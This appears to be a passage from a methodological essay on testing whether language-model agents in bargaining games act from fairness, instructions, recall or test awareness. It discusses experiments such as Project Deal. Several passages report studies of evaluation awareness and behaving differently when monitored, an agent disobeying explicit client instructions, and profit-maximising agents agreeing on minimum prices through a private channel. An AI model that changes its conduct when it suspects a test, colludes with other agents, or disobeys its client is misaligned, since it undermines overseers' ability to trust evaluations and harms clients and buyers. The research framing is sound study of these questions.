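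In a similar test, the researcher adds something to the prompt that shifts the offer, then checks whether the agent's reasoning mentions it. In experiments by Polachek and colleagues, for example, Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers rose sharply when the prompt repeated its request to respond as a human. If such a model explained its higher offers only by the risk of refusal, its reasoning would leave out the repeated request, which the researcher knows raised them. But the stated reason could still be true, though incomplete, because the repeated request might have worked by making the model expect a more easily offended responder.

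### Editing the reasoning

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and observe the choice. Suppose a model with 10 to divide writes that offers below 5 will probably be rejected, and then offers 5. The researcher changes that sentence to say that the responder will accept any positive amount, and reruns the model from there. A selfish agent whose reasoning produced the offer should now offer 1, while an agent with a β of 0.6 should still offer 5. If the model's argument sounds selfish but it offers 5 whatever the argument says about refusal, the argument probably had little influence on the offer.

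A researcher can test whether a sentence in the agent's reasoning affects its offer by changing what the sentence means and seeing whether the offer changes. Any interruption might change the offer, so the researcher should also reword the sentence without changing its meaning and, separately, alter a sentence that should not matter, such as a remark about the currency. The result counts as evidence only if the offer changes more after the edit to the meaning than after the other two edits. The researcher should repeat each edit many times, because the same model can make different offers from the same text.

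In another version, the researcher stops the model's reasoning after each sentence and immediately asks for its offer. If the model offers 5 before giving any reason and at every later point, it probably didn't need the reasons to reach that figure. If the offer starts at 2 and rises to 5 only after a passage about refusal, that passage probably affected the offer.

Edited reasoning can also mislead. A model may treat an inserted sentence as information from the user or as an instruction. It may also correct a sentence that conflicts with the rules a few lines later, so the researcher has to read what the model writes after the edit. An edit that changes the offer shows that the reasoning can affect the choice, but not that the original reasoning was complete or that the model would rely on it when asked for an offer with no explanation. Asking for offers without reasoning is an easy extra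 check. If these match the offers made with reasoning, the reasoning may have little effect on the offers. If they differ, the researcher has to decide which condition is closer to how people will use the agent.

### Changing the model's internal activations

Reasoning text is only the visible output of a calculation. While a language model processes a prompt, it produces lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to compute each word it writes. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can record and alter these numbers. Araujo and Uhlig ran five of their six models this way. They could use the sixth, GPT-5 mini, only through OpenAI's online service, which would not have let them record or alter its activations.

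The basic method compares two sets of prompts that differ in one respect. For fear of refusal, one set might describe responders who can refuse and the other responders who can't. The researcher averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that represents the difference between the two situations. Adding a multiple of it while the model plays a new game pushes the model towards one of them:

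new activations = old activations + c × direction

where *c* sets the strength of the push. If the offer changes, the researcher has altered something that affects the choice without relying on the model's own account of its reasons.

The dictator game is a good place to try this because the recipient can't refuse, so beliefs about acceptance shouldn't affect what a dictator gives. Comparing the results with the ultimatum game makes the test more informative. A direction that represents fear of refusal should raise a selfish agent's ultimatum offers without changing its dictator gifts, while one that represents a dislike of being ahead should raise both. If a supposed "fear of refusal" direction made a model more generous as a dictator, the label would be wrong or at least incomplete.

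Even a large effect would not show that the model has a fairness preference. The two sets of prompts may differ in more ways than the researcher intended, so the direction may also reflect politeness, obedience or a change of topic. Strong steering can put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. A direction can also raise the amount given just by making the model write larger numbers. The researcher can test for that by asking the dictator how much it will keep instead of how much it will give. The amount kept should fall if the direction increases generosity and rise if it only favours large numbers.

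## Separating the agent's instructions from its own dispositions

People in bargaining experiments usually keep what they win, so researchers can treat their offers as reflecting their own preferences. An AI agent normally divides somebody else's money. If it offers half, it may be doing what its client asked, guessing what the client would want, or following rules set by the firm that deployed it. It may also have a disposition to offer half, a tendency that came from its training and persists across instructions. A client who wants tougher bargaining needs to know which of these explains the offer, because new instructions may not change a disposition.

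An agent can also guess at wishes its client never stated. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports how appropriate people find different choices when a language model acts for someone. In the dictator game, ratings peaked at 5, an even split, whether a person or a model made the decision. An agent that gives half without instructions may therefore have correctly guessed what its client wants, and its choice would look the same as if the agent itself preferred fairness.

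Researchers should also specify in the prompt who receives the proposer's share, because a language model loses nothing by giving away "its own" half, but a client does lose if the model gives away theirs. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, for example, Llama 3.3 70B offered far more when it played for itself against another AI than when it advised a person.

### Four instructions in two games

To separate these influences, a researcher can give the same model different instructions while keeping the rules fixed. One prompt describes only the rules. A second adds an instruction to maximise the proposer's own payoff, and a third adds an instruction to divide the money fairly, with "fairly" defined as equally. A fourth should add an instruction that conflicts with what the researcher expects the model to do by default. Telling the model to maximise the other player's payoff works well, since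 neither a fair nor a selfish proposer would give everything away.

Running each version in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game produces eight conditions. The table lists the predicted ultimatum offer, then the predicted dictator gift, both out of 10. The predictions assume the pessimistic beliefs from the first worked example, in which an offer of 4 succeeds with probability 0.8 and an offer of 5 or more always succeeds.

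| Instruction | Agent that does what it is told | Agent whose fairness preference outweighs the instruction | Selfish agent that ignores the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No prediction | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |
| Maximise own payoff | 5, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |
| Divide equally | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |
| Maximise the other player's payoff | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |

An agent that follows an instruction to maximise its own payoff offers 5 in the ultimatum game, for the same reason as the selfish proposer in the first example, and gives 0 in the dictator game. An agent whose preference for fairness outweighs the instruction offers 5 in both. A client who saw only the ultimatum offer could not tell whether the agent had followed the instruction.

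Researchers also need to run the dictator game under more than one instruction, because an agent that gives 0 when told to maximise its own payoff may be obedient or may be selfish anyway. When told to divide equally, the obedient agent gives 5 and the selfish one still gives 0. Researchers should report the effect of the instructions separately for each game. Changing "divide equally" to "maximise own payoff" lowers the obedient agent's dictator gift by 5 but doesn't change its ultimatum offer, so an average over both games would make it look as if the agent only half complied.

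Under the more optimistic beliefs in the stated-beliefs example, a compliant agent would offer 3 in the ultimatum game and the fair agent would still offer 5, so that game would also distinguish them.

### Partial compliance

An agent may give an instruction some weight without following it completely. Suppose it puts a weight *w* on the stated objective of maximising its own payoff and 1 − *w* on its own preferences, which follow Fehr and Schmidt's formula. When it is ahead, it values a division at

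(1 − w)(x − β(x − y)) + w · x = x − (1 − w)β(x − y)

The instruction has the same effect as reducing β to (1 − *w*)β. A dictator with this formula gives half only if (1 − *w*)β is above 0.5. If β is 0.6, *w* must be below one sixth. An agent with a *w* of 0.2 therefore gives nothing, just like a fully compliant one, even though four fifths of the weight is still on its own preferences.

The 21 choices that Blanco and colleagues gave their dictators allow a finer measurement of this. Suppose an agent without instructions switches from the unequal outcome to the equal one when the equal outcome pays 8 each, which implies a β of 0.6. If the instruction to maximise its own payoff moves the switching point to 14, the reduced weight is 0.3 and *w* is one half. This calculation treats the agent's choices without instructions as its own preferences, which they may not be.

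### The condition without instructions

Even a prompt that sets no goal contains some guidance. Many models receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer or firm places before the user's message. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested how much the system prompt matters by giving eight models a dictator game with 10 dollars under eight different system prompts. One was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant," and four were longer prompts from the chat products DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Each combination of model and system prompt produced up to 100 choices, from ten neutral wordings of the game repeated ten times.

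Most models usually split the money equally. The short prompts had little effect on any model except Mixtral 8x7B. DeepSeek's product prompt made DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 70B markedly more generous, and Grok's prompt had a similar effect on the last three. Claude's prompt had no significant effect on any model. The paper is inconsistent about Llama, which it also lists among the models that did not change significantly. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

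A researcher who tested GPT-4.1 mini only under DeepSeek's prompt would have attributed its generosity entirely to the model, when some of it came from the prompt. Running the eight conditions under at least two system prompts would reveal the prompt's effect.

Einwiller and colleagues suggest several reasons for the equal splits, including biases from training, a lack of goals, and a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer. Their prompts were neutral, so the results cannot distinguish between these reasons. Telling the model to maximise its own payoff would help, because a model that splits equally only as a safe answer when it has no goal should then keep the money, while one with a strong preference for fairness should still share it.

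Payment raises a related problem when researchers repeat human experiments with AI agents. Forsythe and colleagues divided 230 students among six conditions that varied the game, the sum and whether the money was real, and dictators gave more when it was not. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes a reconstruction of all six conditions for AI agents, without laboratory payments. The paid and unpaid conditions can then differ only in wording, so for a model the difference resembles a change in instructions more than a change in incentives.

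### Disobedience, defaults and lack of skill

An agent may earn its client less than it could have because its instructions were vague, because it lacked skill, or because it disobeyed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent, "buy me new shoes". The person also cares about size, budget and timing, but an agent may take the request literally and ignore them. Similarly, a buyer who asks for "a good price" hasn't said whether to preserve the supplier's goodwill. An agent that pays a little extra to preserve it is following a default, which is how it behaves when its instructions don't cover the situation. An agent disobeys when it understands an explicit instruction, can carry it out, and does something else. An agent that lacks skill tries to carry out the instruction and fails.

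Suppose a prompt tells an agent to maximise its client's payoff from a sum of 10. The prompt also gives the acceptance probabilities from the example of stated beliefs, which make 3 the best offer. The agent offers 5 instead.

The researcher can ask separate copies of the model which offer has the highest expected payoff. If they often answer 5, the agent probably got the arithmetic wrong. If they reliably answer 3, the agent may have assumed that the client dislikes risk or wants to treat the responder well. The researcher can then tell the agent that the client cares only about the average payoff and will never meet the responder again. An agent that was relying on such an assumption should now offer 3. If it still offers 5, and can correctly restate what the client wants, disobedience is the most likely explanation. The dictator game is a further check because it requires no calculation.

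Disobedience still doesn't show that the agent prefers fairness. The agent may be giving priority to a rule in its system prompt, or to a general rule about treating other people well that it learned in training. Giving it a chance to be generous where no such rule applies would help to distinguish a preference for fairness from rule-following.

Agents can also cooperate as a way of following selfish instructions. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight profit-maximising agents all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices through a public list. An observer who saw only that the agents avoided undercutting their rivals might mistake this for consideration towards them.

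Instructions to a responder need equally careful wording. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) studies responders that accept or reject an offer from a proposer who has 100 tokens. It compares neutral agents with no instruction, agents with a persona (an instruction about which character or priorities to adopt) focused on altruism and fairness, and agents whose internal activations the researchers change.

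Altruism and fairness can lead to opposite responses to the same offer. If the proposer offers 20, an altruistic responder accepts, because refusing would cost the proposer 80. A responder that dislikes inequality refuses if α, the weight it puts on getting less than the proposer, is above one third. A persona that combines altruism and fairness could therefore raise or lower the acceptance rate, and either result could count as compliance. Separate personas for altruism and equal treatment would avoid this ambiguity.

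### Seven instructions against one another

In longer negotiations, how well an instruction works also depends on the opponent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote seven prompts for a game between a buyer and a seller, including "fully rational", "fairness valuing" and "Tit-for-Tat". They paired each prompt with every other and with itself. The buyer had a private budget and the seller a private cost. If they agreed on a price, the buyer earned the budget minus the price and the seller earned the price minus the cost. Otherwise, both got nothing.

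No prompt was consistently the best across opponents, and Liu and colleagues prove that no single strategy could be. For example, one opponent might concede only after a particular message, and another only after a different one. Experience also helped little when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained for 20 episodes. Their rewards in the last five episodes were mostly no better than in the first five.

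This factorial experiment tests every combination of the chosen conditions, but it measures the agents' rewards, not whether they follow their prompts. A "fairness valuing" buyer might earn little because it follows the prompt or because it bargains badly. A "fully rational" buyer might earn half the gains because its opponent is tough or because it ignores the prompt. To separate these explanations, the researcher could add a version in which the buyer knows the seller's cost and the seller must accept any price that covers it. A buyer that maximises its own payoff would then pay exactly the cost, and one that wants equal gains would pay halfway between the cost and the budget.

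### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested instructions and models in a market for real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each interview lasted less than ten minutes and supplied the system prompt for that person's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anybody.

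Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Employees exchanged goods according to one of the Opus-only runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The table gives the estimated effects of the model and of an instruction to bargain aggressively. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

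| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku: deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller: price of the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer: price of the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Aggressive seller: chance that an item sells | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
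| Aggressive buyer: price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

The price differences are large relative to the median price of 12 dollars. Aggressive sellers got about 6 dollars more per item sold, but they had also named asking prices about 26 dollars higher in their interviews. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect of the aggressive instruction.

Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence for the model effect is fairly strong, because people were randomly assigned a model. The evidence that instructions hardly mattered is weaker. People chose their own instructions, so aggressive sellers may have differed from the others in what they owned and how much they wanted to sell it. The estimates are also imprecise. For aggressive buyers, the published p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −3.3 to +4.5 dollars,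 which includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus as buyer.

An asking price is also an instruction, so adjusting for it removes the effect of telling the agent to ask for more and leaves only the effect of telling it to be aggressive. Project Deal therefore suggests that instructions about style had little effect on prices, but it leaves open how much instructions about price mattered. The agents did follow some instructions about style closely. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept up the act through its listings and negotiations.

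Clients' impressions would have revealed little about whom the agents served. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair.

### Why a model effect is not yet a value

Haiku sold for less and paid more. Either caring more about the other side or being worse at bargaining would produce this result, so prices alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

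Opus asked 60 dollars for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for 65. Haiku asked 40 for the same ruby and settled for 35. Haiku may have wanted to be kind to buyers, but it may also have underestimated what they would pay. To help distinguish these explanations, a researcher could give both models the same opening price and ask each what it expects buyers to accept.

Some behaviour that looks like personal taste came from the instructions or from imitation. One employee told her agent to buy itself a gift for under 5 dollars, and it offered 3 dollars for 19 ping-pong balls. She decided that the agent would buy itself something, and a single purchase doesn't show a lasting liking for ping-pong balls. Another agent wrote about moving into a new home, and Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person online. Such a model might also haggle the way it expects people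 to.

The main problem in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, was that the agents lacked information about their clients. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading. Their agents then traded books with one another. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, where guessing would get 22 or 23.

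An agent with only a rough idea of its client's taste may give up a book that the client would have loved. The trade could look like generosity or disobedience even though the agent was faithfully pursuing the wrong ranking. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to missing information and says the agents traded well. Giving some agents their clients' actual rankings would show how much of a bad trade came from missing information.

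Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This improves on Project Deal, where people had chosen their own instructions, because the researchers varied the instructions themselves. But any such comparison depends on which models and instructions are included. Using very different models and similar instructions will tend to produce a large effect for the model and a small one for the instructions. An instruction to accept any first offer, for example, would probably change outcomes a great deal.

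A version of the dictator game could separate generosity from the other explanations in a market like Project Deal's. The researcher would tell the agent selling the ruby that the buyer will pay any price up to 60 dollars, that no other buyer is interested, and that the client wants as much money as possible. The agent would then need no bargaining skill, no guess about the right opening price and no further information about the client to ask for 60. If Haiku and Opus both asked for 60, their different results in the open market would probably reflect skill or expectations. If Haiku asked for only 40, the researcher would have reason to suspect it was favouring the buyer, and could check by telling it to charge a fair price, or the lowest price possible, and seeing whether its price changed.

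## Ruling out wording, recall and awareness of being tested

An agent may give away half of a sum even when the recipient cannot refuse the split and the agent has been told to keep as much as it can. That would be good evidence that it prefers fairness, but the agent may instead be reacting to the wording of the prompt, repeating what it has read about a famous game, or behaving well because it recognises a test.

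### The same game in different words

If an agent's offer depends on how it ranks the outcomes, the offer should stay the same when only the description changes. A researcher can paraphrase the rules, reverse the order of the options, relabel them, or write 10 dollars as 1,000 cents. If offers vary more between these versions than between repetitions of one version, the description is affecting them. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tested this in the prisoner's dilemma by changing the order and labels of the options and switching between points, dollars and coins. *Sparks of Rationality* used several equivalent wordings of the dictator game at every whole-dollar sum from 5 to 15. The model can give only whole dollars, so it cannot answer "half" when the sum is odd.

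In *Benevolent Dictators?* (November 2025), Einwiller and colleagues varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, using the same ten neutral wordings throughout. The eight amounts included numbers with 10 and 20 decimal places, and the eight units included several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice. They tested DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

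Equal splits remained the norm whatever the amount or unit. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely did anything else. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini were erratic, and Mixtral was too, to some extent. When models departed from an equal split, they mostly gave away more than half, although Qwen kept more for itself than the others did. Gemini became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people tend to become less generous. It also gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

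The Bitcoin result is the clearest sign of an artefact, because the two terms mean the same thing. A change from dollars to litres of water is harder to interpret because an agent might reasonably share water differently from money. Some of the erratic results could also come from how the researchers recorded the answers. Each model replied freely and then extracted the figures from its own reply, so a model that misread its reply would have looked inconsistent. Using one fixed program to read every model's answers would avoid this.

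The answer format can also affect results. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on several games, including the dictator and ultimatum games. Replacing open answers with a list of choices significantly changed the models' outputs in about half of the games. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 12 published experiments with language models, only four of which reported how many answers were invalid. If a model refuses to play whenever it would otherwise have kept the money, excluding its refusals makes it look more generous than it is.

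Some changes of wording add information, so a researcher should analyse them separately from changes that affect only presentation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this for twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Changes of content, such as a new persona or an instruction to reason step by step, significantly altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes of presentation did so in only 8 of 71, but some of those effects were very large. Listing the two actions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1 8B.

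An offer that stays the same through all of these changes may still not express a value, because a model that has learned to answer "half" to any question about sharing would also make the same offer each time. If an offer changes, the researcher has to check that the versions were equivalent. For example, "How will you split the money?" suggests equal shares more strongly than "How much will you give?"

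### An early study of stable preferences

In *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024) tested whether 19 models, all now old, reliably prefer an option worth more points. A prompt described three options, worth 5, 10 and 20 points, and they measured how likely the model was to call each one "best". They used all 36 combinations of label order and value, then repeated the test with "worst", which should reverse the ranking of a model with a consistent preference.

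Few models passed. Smaller ones tended to react to the labels, while larger ones tended to follow the points. Roberts and colleagues then created 50 slightly damaged copies of each model by randomly switching off parts of its network. The preference persisted in Solar and Mistral but often did not in Gemma and Llama 2. This test differs from paraphrasing because it changes the model instead of the prompt.

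Solar and Mistral still preferred to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma disguised as a story about two roommates sharing an air conditioner. When the shared machine was a life-support system, they leaned towards self-interest. Roberts and colleagues see this as a human-like response to higher stakes. But the second story also replaced comfort with survival, so the comparison doesn't show whether the size of the stakes caused the shift.

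### Why a thousand answers may count as one

Many language-model experiments report hundreds of answers to a single prompt. If the prompt's wording causes a misreading, all of the answers will share it. A hundred conversations with one model are repeated samples from the same system, unlike a hundred human subjects, who each have their own preferences.

Suppose a researcher wants a model's average offer across all reasonable wordings of a game with a sum of 100. Let σ be the standard deviation of the offers made under one wording, and τ the standard deviation of the average offers under different wordings. With *k* randomly chosen wordings and *n* answers to each, the standard error of the overall average is

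√(τ²/k + σ²/(kn))

Collecting more answers to each wording shrinks only the second term. If σ is 5 and τ is 15, a thousand answers to one wording give a standard error of 15. Ten answers to each of ten wordings reduce it to 4.8, and one answer to each of fifty wordings reduces it to 2.2, with only fifty answers in total.

A model can make consistent offers across repeated runs and still be sensitive to how the game is presented. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, Qwen3-4B made nearly identical offers in 300 ultimatum games (six runs of 50), averaging 50 per cent. But across versions that differed only in presentation, its average offer varied by 49 percentage points. The exact range is uncertain because each version had just two runs.

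Fifty wordings are not a random sample if one person writes them all using the same textbook phrases. It would help to have several people describe the game without seeing the original prompt. The researcher should then treat each wording as one observation of the model and publish the average for each wording.

### When half is no longer a sensible offer

A model may recognise the ultimatum game in any wording, so paraphrasing cannot rule out recall. Changing the payoffs can rule it out if the remembered answer becomes a bad one. Suppose the players divide a sum of 10 in whole units. If the responder refuses, the proposer gets nothing as usual, but the responder gets 6. The prompt tells the proposer that the responder will choose whichever outcome pays the responder more.

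A model that repeats the usual answer still offers 5 and gets nothing, because the responder refuses. An offer of 6 leaves the responder indifferent, so a proposer who wants to be sure of acceptance has to offer 7 and keep 3.

A proposer who dislikes inequality also offers 7. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, keeping 3 while the responder gets 7 is worth 3 − 4α to the proposer, where α is the weight on being behind. If the responder refuses, the proposer gets 0 and the responder gets 6, which is worth −6α to the proposer. This is lower for every α that the formula allows. The game can therefore distinguish recall from reasoning, but not fairness from selfishness.

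Other refusal payments can do that. The table assumes that the responder refuses when indifferent.

| Responder's payment for refusing | Recalled offer | Selfish proposer | Proposer with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

A payment of 4 cannot distinguish the three kinds of proposer, because they all offer 5. A payment of 2 identifies the selfish proposer, and a payment of 6 identifies the model that repeats a remembered answer, so a researcher who runs both can tell all three apart.

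The statement about the responder is essential because, without it, a proposer might reasonably expect the responder to care about fairness. If such a responder refused an offer of 5, it would end up 6 ahead, which is worth 6 − 6β to it, while accepting is worth 5. Any responder with a β above one sixth would accept, so offering 5 could be a sound strategy.

Even with that statement, a model may offer 5 because it got the arithmetic wrong, or because it believes half is the right offer whatever the responder does. Asking separate copies of the model how the responder will react to an offer of 5 helps detect arithmetic errors. An offer of 7 shows that the model can use the altered payoffs. But the model might still rely on memory when the game looks familiar, so its offer of 5 in the standard version remains ambiguous.

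### Twelve models with an altered refusal payment

Bin Tareaf ran a similar test on responders. The sum was 100, and refusing paid the responder either nothing or 40. He presented a fixed list of nine offers, from 10 to 50, so that each model faced the ones that mattered. People often refuse offers below about a third of the sum, but when refusing pays 40, a responder who wants the most money should refuse anything below 40. Therefore, only offers between roughly 30 and 40 can distinguish a model that recalls the human threshold from one that calculates its own.

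Only one of the twelve models put its threshold in the right place. R1-Distill, a small model and the only one in the group trained for step-by-step reasoning, refused offers of 10 to 37 in over 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even an offer of 10 when refusing would have paid 40.

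Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which left it 7 and 3 points worse off than refusing. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised human threshold. But a responder that cares about the proposer could deliberately accept 37, since it loses only 3 points and the proposer gets 63. The model's behaviour in another game is better evidence of recall. Bin Tareaf changed a ten-round prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always scored higher. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, as if defecting still scored higher.

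The same method works outside bargaining. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) used payoffs that make the equilibrium one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors, so a player who remembers only the familiar answer gets the proportions wrong.

### Hiding the famous game

A researcher can also keep the payoffs and disguise the game. For example, two firms could save 10,000 dollars by sharing a delivery lorry, with one firm proposing how to divide the saving and the other free to decline. This is an ultimatum game without the usual name or role labels. By contrast, *BehaviorBench* (2026) uses a system prompt saying that the model is "playing an economics game", and labels the players Proposer and Responder in the ultimatum prompt. If a model offers half in the labelled version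 and much less in the lorry version, recall is one possible explanation for the difference.

The story used to disguise the game can also affect what a model offers. A model may think that firms should bargain harder than people, or that partners in a joint project should share equally, so several unrelated stories are better than one. The researcher can also combine disguise with altered payoffs. If a model offers 5 in the textbook version with a refusal payment of 6, but 7 in disguised versions with the same payment, it can evidently do the calculation and seems to abandon it when it recognises the game.

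Asking the model whether it recognises the game is a weaker check. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, the models' answers to that question predicted none of the behaviour he measured. A model can also misidentify the game. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 tended to mistake other games for the prisoner's dilemma.

### Recognising a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". To measure it in *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. They scored each model by how reliably it ranked test transcripts above real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families,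 the newest model tested did best.

Most of the test transcripts were short questions and answers, so the scores don't directly measure how often models recognise economic games. A textbook dictator game is probably easy to recognise, since few clients ask an agent to divide 10 dollars with an anonymous stranger. The question itself may also have led the models to suspect a test. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can avoid this problem because they don't need to ask. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use activations to tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

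Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's choice. The evidence on that is mixed, and none of what follows concerns dividing money. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem changed how often models complied with harmful requests by altering internal signals of test awareness. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

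A model that recognises a test may make a more generous or a more selfish offer. It may share if it thinks the test is about values, or look for the selfish optimum if it thinks the test is about mathematics. It may also keep everything because it has realised that no real recipient exists. Researchers can check for these effects by making the game look more or less like a test while holding the payoffs fixed. In the more realistic version, the division might be one decision in a long purchasing task, with invoices and e-mails from a named supplier. Separate copies of the model can rate how much each version resembles a test.

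If, across many versions, offers rise with ratings of how test-like each version seems, awareness of being tested is a plausible cause. But the more test-like versions also resemble published experiments more closely, so recall could produce the same pattern. Adding a plain notice to a realistic version that says it is an evaluation can raise awareness without bringing back the textbook wording. If the notice doesn't change the offers, the model may already have recognised the test.

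### What models say and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with their decisions in concrete scenarios. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used a stricter standard, requiring 20 models from ten companies to carry out the tasks they chose. It found that the models' preferences over tasks were similar.

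By that stricter standard, most dictator games with language models measure stated preferences, because the model names a figure and no one is paid. Project Deal came closer to measuring revealed preferences because people really exchanged the goods its agents traded. In a dictator game, the researcher could give the agent a payment tool and a small budget of real money, then pay the recipient whatever the agent transfers.

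Questionnaires are especially likely to draw answers that make the model look good. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, 2024) reported that models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 gave more socially desirable answers as they saw more questions from a personality test. A long list of questions about fairness could likewise lead a model to play in a more socially desirable way in a later game in the same conversation.

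How closely an agent's words match its choices also depends on which answers it is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that letting models give a neutral answer when stating their preferences brought those preferences closer to their forced choices. When models could also stay neutral in the concrete scenarios, many did so consistently, and the correlation between stated preferences and choices fell to about zero or below. A weak match between what an agent says about fairness and what it offers may therefore come partly from the answer format.

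In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a less direct way to detect values. They asked models for factual estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version of the prompt, the user would donate to a good cause if the answer exceeded a threshold. In the other, the user would donate if it fell below the threshold. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions, even though the user had asked for the most accurate figure.

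A similar test could show which side a bargaining agent favours without mentioning fairness. The agent is told either that the supplier will pay to repair a returned machine or that the client will, and then estimates the cost of the repair. A lower estimate when the supplier pays suggests that the agent favours the supplier. If the estimates match, the agent may be impartial, or it may favour one side but keep that out of its estimates.

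### Fair in private or fair for an audience

An agent may share because it wants a fairer division or because it wants somebody's approval. In the second case it does not have a fairness preference as defined here, since it would keep the money if nobody were watching. To tell the two apart, the researcher should vary both whether there is an observer and what the observer wants. The table gives the predicted gift in a dictator game with a sum of 10.

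| Agent | Nobody will see the division | A fairness auditor will see it | A client who wants profit will see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness preference (β = 0.6) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wants the observer's approval | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Selfish and indifferent to approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the last column, an agent that seeks approval could look like one that becomes more generous whenever it is watched. The observer must have no power over the agent's or the client's later income, or a selfish agent would also have a strategic reason to share. The agent may also treat the mention of an auditor as an instruction to be fair. The researcher can reduce this risk by stating the same objective in every version, though the agent may still infer what the auditor wants.

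The wording of a sentence about privacy can itself affect how an agent behaves. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) compared agents told they were monitored with agents told they were not, and added a third group told in different words that they were not monitored. The third group's language fell between that of the other two. Since both unmonitored prompts described the same situation, some of the difference must come from wording. The study measured how the agents wrote, and how they divide money might not follow the same pattern. A version for the dictator game should use several phrasings of each condition, plus a control sentence about something irrelevant, such as where the firm stores its invoices.

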